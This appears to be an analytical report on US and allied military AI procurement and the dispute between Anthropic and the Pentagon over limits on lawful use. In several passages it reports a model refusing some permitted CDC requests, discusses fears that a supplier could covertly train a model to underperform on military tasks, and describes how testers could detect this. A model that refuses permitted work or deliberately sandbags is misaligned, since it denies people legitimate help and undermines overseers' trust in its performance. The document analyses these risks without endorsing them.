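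Testers can't grade one such answer, but over many they can check whether the model is well calibrated and whether it gives higher figures before real attacks than before exercises. A biased model could still pass both checks. Suppose the model rates 200 troop movements at 30%, 100 of them by country A and 100 by country B, and 60 attacks follow, so its calibration looks perfect. If A carried out 50 of those attacks and B only 10, the model badly underestimates the risk from A and overestimates the risk from B. A benchmark that measured calibration separately for each country would be valuable because it would expose this bias.

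No intelligence service is likely to have 200 recent cases of this kind, so testers might use paired questions instead. They could invent a crisis, swap the names of the two countries and see whether the probability changes. They could also ask the same question twice, first as an officer who seems to want a strike and then as one who seems to oppose it. The wording shouldn't affect the enemy's plans, so a large difference between the answers would reveal a bias even if nobody knew the right one. However, a model that answered 30% to everything would pass. Swapping names can also mislead, because a country that has invaded its neighbours twice deserves a higher estimate than one that never has.

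A briefing can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. It might describe a brigade's move in detail and leave out that the same brigade exercises there every autumn. Intelligence Community Directive 203 addresses this by requiring American analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and consider alternatives. Graders could check a model's briefings for the same things. Objectivity in this sense goes beyond accuracy and calibration, and testers could assess it without asking whether a model is liberal or conservative.

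Other questions have no neutral answer. Whether a border raid was a "provocation" depends partly on the politics of whoever describes it, and anyone writing a benchmark would have to choose an answer. Officials might also mark a model down for an unwelcome judgement, for example that bombing will not make a government surrender. A department that bought models on that basis would get software that confirms its existing views, which is a dangerous fault in an intelligence tool.

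Outsiders could judge this risk better if they knew how the department scores objectivity. The benchmarks were due on 9 April 2026, but it is unclear whether officials completed or published them, or who is now responsible for them. An announcement in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes a new Super Intelligence Office that supports Maven, but does not establish whether the new office has taken over the Chief Digital and AI Office's work on the criterion.

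### The purchasing provisions of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 gives performance a firmer place than the January strategy does. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to adopt only AI that is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to choose technologies "optimized for their intended use". A buyer who followed this would consider a model's purpose before its novelty. The memorandum also requires rigorous testing but sets no thresholds, and its requirement that AI be designed to be reliable is weaker than a requirement that it be shown to be so.

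Speed remains a priority. Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

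Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to block, disable or degrade a system that forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. This is hard to satisfy if the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier could switch it off even if the contract forbids that. An agency would be safer with a copy on government computers, but it would still need the supplier for every new version. The 30-day criterion therefore preserves some of the dependence that NSPM-11 is meant to end. The approval rule could also delay a supplier's fix for a security flaw.

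As far as the law permits, agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even if the companies are only subcontractors. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year for relationships that national security requires, and must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

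Because reliability is one of those policies, a supplier whose models kept failing could lose its contracts under this provision. A supplier of very accurate models could also lose its contracts if officials decided that it had embedded "ideological bias" or kept the ability to block a lawful operation. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern or how a company can contest the finding. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client advisory *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, so future contracts may settle some of these questions.

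The Barrier Removal Board presumably cannot waive NSPM-11, because the president issued it. The board might still be able to waive the tests and thresholds that the department adopts to carry out the memorandum.

There is little public evidence on which of its deadlines, if any, officials met. The update to Directive 3000.09, apparently still unpublished, was due on 3 September 2026, along with a classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The revised purchasing procedures and the standard test methods were due on 3 October.

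NSPM-11 says the governance policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets out those rules, which require agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and keep monitoring it afterward. If officials copied those rules, they would restore part of what the administration removed when it rescinded Biden's memorandum.

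### The Government Accountability Office's review

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is a rare account of how projects apply the older principles. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected project each, including automatic target recognition. It also examined the office that oversees responsible AI.

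| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Projects whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Projects with requirements not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Tasks in the responsible-AI plan still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

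The figures on individual projects need care, because the six teams that identified risks may have looked harder than the other four. Press accounts also differ on the projects' requirements. KJZZ reports that four officials said their projects' requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states more strongly that none of the requirements matched. In either case, a supplier has little reason to meet a standard that isn't in its requirements.

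Quick deployment makes sense if staff can spot and withdraw a bad model, but three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor the model. The sample is too small to show how common this is across the department. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten projects at random from the 378, the result would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, when a team may not have planned for monitoring yet. The survey asked about procedures and did not measure errors, so it doesn't show that any of the systems is unsafe.

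According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets. Some of the neglect began before the January strategy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that more collaboration might have eased.

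The auditors recommended that the department give the council a charter that defines roles and sets a schedule of meetings, and that it address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Its officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the Chief Digital and AI Office was being restructured. The auditors also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to implement earlier recommendations, including one to define which organisations are responsible for which AI activities.

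The auditors argued, as the department's own 2022 plan had, that forces adopt AI faster when they can trust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, soldiers also learn when a tool works from the testing and training that protect against misuse. His argument holds for much of the 2020 list, including reliability and the ability to switch a system off, but less for limits on uses that work well yet are wrong for other reasons.

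The Department of Defense may also be losing information about its own purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from buying AI and apply them to later contracts, and ExecutiveGov names the department among those that fell short. These records matter more when a buyer replaces its models every few months, because staff may otherwise repeat a mistake before anyone has recorded it.

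### Japan

Japan's defence ministry published its Defence AI Vision on 27 November 2026. Its five principles preserve human authority over decisions and require compliance with international and domestic law. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* quotes the central rule that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The ministry's first AI policy, in 2024, required only that "human involvement must be ensured". In the new document, the ministry also warns staff against blindly accepting AI recommendations.

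The document also calls for safe, reliable and transparent systems, and UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*, citing The Japan Times, adds that work on a new system should begin by identifying an operational need. Under the American strategy, by contrast, the department is to give soldiers the latest models and learn from how they use them. A buyer who starts from a need has already taken the first step of a proper test, which is to state what the system is for, although experiments can reveal uses that no planner thought of.

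Like the United States, Japan wants to avoid depending too heavily on one supplier. It plans to make its systems work with those of its allies while keeping independent command and control over sensitive data. ABC Color's *Japón ampliará el uso militar de la IA* (2026) reports that the ministry also wants to protect its models and algorithms against attack and manipulation, so that AI does not become "a new vulnerability".

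Japan's more detailed rules date from 2025 and cover research and development of equipment that contains AI. The Japan News' *Japan Govt Unveils Guidelines for Managing AI-Incorporated Defense Systems* (2025) describes a review in three stages:

1. Officials classify the equipment as high-risk or low-risk, depending on how the AI's judgement affects its destructive power.
2. If it is high-risk, they check before development starts that it would comply with international and domestic law. They cancel the project if it would be a lethal autonomous weapon that selects targets without a person.
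3. A technical review then checks that the design allows human control and has safeguards against malfunction.

The guidelines classify missile launches in which AI helps to identify targets as high-risk. They therefore cover some software that only assists a person, while the American directive on autonomous weapons mostly leaves such software out. Contractors have to disclose their algorithms and other relevant information, but in 2025 the ministry had not yet decided how to get them to cooperate. That may be difficult with a foreign company whose model is a trade secret. It is also unclear from the published account whether the rules cover a ready-made commercial language model that the ministry buys.

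### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They build on five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The reliability principle requires a system to perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those limits, especially when a system learns or moves to a new setting. This resembles qualifying software for a stated use, and it would count against installing a new model for targeting simply because it is new.

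The British rules also assign responsibility to particular people. Parts of the UK Ministry of Defence have senior officers for responsible AI, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers their work. If a team skips a test, there is a named person to ask why, although naming an officer doesn't make a model more accurate.

NATO's members agreed on six principles in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle closely follows the American wording of 2020 in calling for well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. The principles don't set error rates, and member states buy most of their equipment themselves, so the effect on purchasing depends largely on how each state applies them.

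The British and NATO principles use "bias" in a different sense from the American objectivity criterion. They are mainly concerned with unwanted bias in data and output that leads to unfair or harmful results. For example, a speech system is biased in this sense if it misunderstands one dialect twice as often as another. Testers can measure that from its error rates without deciding which political opinions are neutral.

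NATO has also bought quickly. In March 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational command, and it stressed in its announcement that the purchase took only six months from outlining the requirement. That timeline doesn't show how well anyone tested the product against the six principles.

The main criteria compare as follows:

| Government or body | Performance | Human judgement and law | Speed and supply |
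|---|---|---|---|
| United States, January 2026 strategy | Objectivity benchmarks; measures of usage and effect on the mission | Any-lawful-use clauses | Latest models within 30 days of public release; replaceable components |
| United States, NSPM-11 | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design; testing required | Compliance with law and policy; commanders accountable | Several suppliers; no company able to disable a system; termination for repeated non-compliance |
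| Japan, 2025 guidelines and 2026 vision | Safe, reliable and transparent; technical review of high-risk equipment | Human command and responsibility; legal review; no fully autonomous lethal weapons | No excessive dependence on one supplier; adaptable systems |
| United Kingdom, 2022 principles and 2024 rules | Reliable, robust and secure, with continued review and testing | Human-centricity; clear responsibility; users who understand the system | No equivalent of the 30-day criterion |
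| NATO, 2021 principles | Tested for well-defined uses throughout a system's life | Lawful, accountable, traceable and governable | No equivalent of the 30-day criterion; acquired Maven within six months |

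## Whether a supplier may restrict lawful military use

The January 2026 strategy ordered an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a supplier's AI for every purpose the law permits. The clause rules out use restrictions, the limits that suppliers set on their products by contract or policy. Anthropic refused to give up two such restrictions and lost its military business. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Department of Defense could lawfully label the company a supply-chain risk.

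### From the contract to the ban

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had accepted those limits and, after 18 months of vetting, had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

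The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

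Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's head of policy told the court, in an account the government did not dispute, that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

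Anthropic said the department's latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on the company's two concerns (Fortune, 2026). Amodei also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are not necessarily contradictory, because a department can depend on a product and distrust its maker. That combination is arguably the worst kind of supply-chain risk.

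On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 4 March the company received formal notices designating it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Michael's memo justifying one of the designations called Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat, but that same morning he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." The talks failed, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days.

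### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes at issue have separate routes to judicial review. The District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252 of the defence code and to the orders by Trump and Hegseth. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the challenge under section 4713 of the procurement code.

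| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocks both orders and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Holds both orders and the section 3252 designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

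The March injunction did not require the department to use Claude, and it left the section 4713 designation in force. In April the appeals judges declined to suspend that designation but agreed to decide the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

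In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had first raised the designation after the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for it. Lin also held that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing before the designation, and that the company did not fit section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She did not question the department's right to choose another supplier.

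Meanwhile, the department continued to remove Claude. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had taken them out of Maven.

In the D.C. Circuit's final ruling on 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions" but read the statute as applying to a supplier's actions regardless of motive. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that the statute does not cover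 "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the majority's reading may now allow the government to use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational requirements. Defence contractors must keep Claude out of the work that the designation covers. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about the uncertainty for contractors.

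Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

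### The government's argument

Whether the designations were lawful is a narrower question than whether a supplier should be able to restrict lawful military use at all. Somebody could favour any-lawful-use clauses and still think that the department should simply have bought from another company. The government's case for the clause, as Trump, Hegseth and Michael made it, has three premises:

1. The law sets the limits on what the armed forces may do.
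2. Elected officials and the commanders under them decide what to do within those limits, and they answer for it. A company does not.
3. A supplier that can veto a lawful operation endangers the operation and the troops who carry it out.
4. Therefore the government should buy AI only on terms that allow every lawful use.

Anthropic agrees with much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. The disagreement is mostly over whether Anthropic's two limits amounted to a veto.

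The evidence in California did not support the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might block an operation by switching its model off partway through. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the department's staff ask it. The government's lawyers later backed away from the claim that the company had a back door.

A contract can also cause delay if staff need permission for an exception. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to request one. If his account is right, the objection is serious for missile defence, because a missile could hit before the call ended. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in approving operations beyond the usage limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned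 the use of Claude in an operation. The administrative record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

The model itself might refuse a request. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. A supplier's safeguards can thus obstruct lawful government work without anyone intending it. The department, however, used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers.

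The two courts described the limits differently. Lin found that the usage policy for defence work was "purely contractual", while the appeals court's majority noted Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. Fortune (2026) also reported that the two limits existed both in the contract and in safeguards built into the models. Both descriptions can be true if the contract sets the limits and training also makes the model reluctant to cross them. Testers could check for this reluctance by giving Claude Gov lawful tasks of the two excluded kinds and counting its refusals.

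The government's remaining concern in court was that Anthropic might secretly train future versions of Claude to do some military tasks badly, and that the department might not notice. This would be hard to rule out with randomly chosen requests, which can easily miss a rare kind of failure, but testers could focus on the uses Anthropic has said it objects to.

The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on trust. The government's supporters can argue that a company that has openly put its values above a customer's wishes is more likely to do so covertly. But it is at least as natural to infer the opposite, because a supplier that planned to deceive the department would have no reason to quarrel with it publicly.

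The argument for the clause does not depend on a risk of sabotage, though. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). If each of the eight suppliers authorised for the most highly classified networks had its own list of exclusions, a headquarters would have to check the terms every time it moved work from one model to another, perhaps during a battle. A single rule for all suppliers would avoid this, and "any lawful use" is the simplest candidate.

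### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic gives different reasons for its two limits. It rules out fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are unreliable. Amodei adds that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. He does not object to the weapons in principle. He calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and says fully autonomous ones may prove critical too.

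These reasons concern performance, so the limit could end once independent testers had shown a future model to be reliable enough and somebody had built the missing guardrails. But his statement does not give a failure rate at which Anthropic would lift the limit. Without one, the department can't know what it would have to prove, and the company could keep asking for better results.

On mass domestic surveillance, Amodei starts from current law, under which the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person’s life", automatically and for huge numbers of people. Amodei thinks the law permits this only because it has not caught up with the technology. He concludes that such surveillance can be legal and still be incompatible with democratic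 values.

Better test results could not remove that objection, but new legislation might remove part of it. If Congress required a warrant for purchased records, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law had fallen behind, and an any-lawful-use clause would itself exclude searches without a warrant. If Congress instead considered the question and permitted the surveillance, the claim about democratic values would remain.

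The company's reasons sometimes overlapped. In the negotiations it also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, a problem that better engineering could fix. In court it said that giving up its usage limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and it did not confine this claim to surveillance. So Anthropic might hesitate to supply a model for fully autonomous weapons even if the model had passed every test.

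### The limits applied to Minab

In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. He said that if it had, that use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

His answer follows from how Anthropic words its limits. The company defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. American officers say people made the final decisions in Iran, and the surveillance limit protects Americans. Claude could therefore have summarised the outdated record or moved the school up the list of recommended targets without breaking either limit.

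The concern about reliability behind Anthropic's weapons limit seems to apply to more uses than the limit covers. A model that is too unreliable to choose a target alone makes just as many mistakes when it recommends one. The only added protection is the person who approves the recommendation. How much that helps depends on how carefully they review it, which the limit does not take into account.

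Anthropic has a reason not to set rules for how officers review targets. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the company's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A rule about how long officers must study a target, or how recent their pictures must be, would have put Anthropic much closer to the operational role that the government accused it of wanting. Neither of Anthropic's limits requires careful review, so a buyer who wants it has to require it through its own procedures or the law.

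The Minab remark also shows that the dispute was narrow. The department banned the company over two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. DW reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February that the military had no interest in either and called such surveillance illegal.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

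OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI has not published the full agreement, but Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, examined the disclosed terms in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

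| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Most uses allowed, two excluded | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | Limits refer to existing department policy |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | No use by the department's intelligence agencies without a new agreement |
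| Who interprets the limits | The supplier has a say | Mainly the government |
| Technical control after delivery | None | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own monitoring and filters |

The surveillance wording dates from 2 March, when Altman announced amendments after a public backlash. Tillipman questions how much it prevents. If an analyst asks for everyone in contact with a foreign suspect and the software returns profiles of 400 Americans, the department could say it never intended to monitor them. Judging by the published extracts, the contract does not define domestic surveillance. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If that wording works as OpenAI suggests, a later weakening of the directive on autonomous weapons would not loosen the contract's restrictions.

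Amodei was harsher in a message to his staff that leaked in early March. He called the safeguards that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He apologised for the tone the next day and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

In one respect OpenAI has kept more power than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, its cleared staff stay involved, and it can update the filters that check whether its limits hold. Anthropic could no longer see or change its model after handing it over. If a filter blocked a lawful request during an operation, OpenAI would have done what the department said it feared from Anthropic. Tillipman calls this an unresolved tension. She thinks the January strategy suggests how the department would resolve it, because officials are instructed there to use models "free from usage policy constraints that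 may limit lawful military applications". Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would accept the safeguards to get the best models.

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and xAI's Grok joined it later. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. That month, however, more than 100 Google employees signed a letter asking for similar limits on Gemini, though the letter is not evidence of what the company agreed to. Altman predicted that xAI would in effect tell the department "We’ll do whatever you want", but he was describing a competitor. If officials followed the January order, every supplier's contract has contained the any-lawful-use clause since July.

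The rule may spread beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing a request because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". A company that wanted to keep a restriction might then have to give up most federal business.

### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's strongest argument for having a say is that it knows its own product. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft maker publishes a maximum load for the same reason. But this knowledge is a better reason for a warning than for a ban. The department could read Anthropic's test results, run its own tests on classified data and decide to accept the risk. It also knows more than the company does about how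 its forces would use the model. Anthropic's expertise matters less for surveillance. Engineers can explain what a model could infer from a person's purchases and phone locations, but they have no special authority on how much a government should know about its citizens.

Private companies also lack a public mandate. Voters can punish a president who misuses AI, but they cannot remove Amodei, and the next chief executive might exclude uses that most people support. This objection is stronger when a supplier is hard to replace. A company that refuses merely loses a contract if several others offer comparable models, but if the forces depend on that one company, its terms can become policy for all of them. Commanders depended heavily on Claude. According to a *Washington Post* report that Tillipman cites, the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement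 was ready. Yet the department replaced it in about seven months, so Anthropic's refusal burdened the military but did not give the company lasting control.

A defender of Anthropic can add that a supplier does not govern by declining to sell, just as a printing firm does not take over an election by refusing to print a leaflet. The comparison works for a supplier that states its terms before the sale, as Anthropic did, but would fail for one that withdrew its product in the middle of a war. Amodei's repeated offers to help the department move to another supplier reduce the worry about withdrawal.

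Relying on the law alone also has a weakness, because the law sets only a minimum standard and can change. The department is the first to decide what the law allows, and it can rewrite any safeguard that is only its own policy. In the exchange over surveillance, Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, while Amodei said that some of it is legal. If Parnell is right, Anthropic's restriction would not have barred anything the department could lawfully do, but if Amodei is right, it covered activities that the any-lawful-use clause permits. The two may have meant different things by "mass surveillance", and neither side has published a definition precise enough to tell.

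Supporters of the clause can answer that following changes in the law is a strength. If Congress tightens a rule, every contract with the clause becomes stricter at once, without renegotiation, and if Congress loosens one, it does so openly and voters can object. This argument is persuasive for statutes but less so for secret legal opinions and internal policies, which can change without voters knowing.

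Tillipman objects to both kinds of contract because she thinks Congress and the courts should settle questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. A contract binds only its parties, and they can amend it without public debate, as OpenAI and the department did within days. Her remedy would leave suppliers with less to restrict, but it gives companies no guidance until Congress acts.

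Even a clear restriction is hard to enforce on a classified network. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or from the department itself. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of agreement that has no standard procedure for disputes unless the parties write one into it. If the forces get the model through another company's product, as they did with Claude through Palantir's Maven, the limits may be in a separate contract that the government is not a party to. Cancelling the agreement would stop future use but could not undo a past strike or search.

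These difficulties weaken both sides' claims. A restriction that the supplier cannot monitor gives the public little protection, but it also gives the supplier little power to interrupt an operation. OpenAI's filters could increase both the protection and the power to interrupt. Alternatively, an inspector with a security clearance, independent of both the supplier and the operational staff, could compare records of the model's use with the contract and report breaches to the department, the company and the relevant committees of Congress. This would not stop a forbidden use as it happened, but it would let somebody outside the chain of command discover one without giving the supplier access to secret requests or a way to block them.
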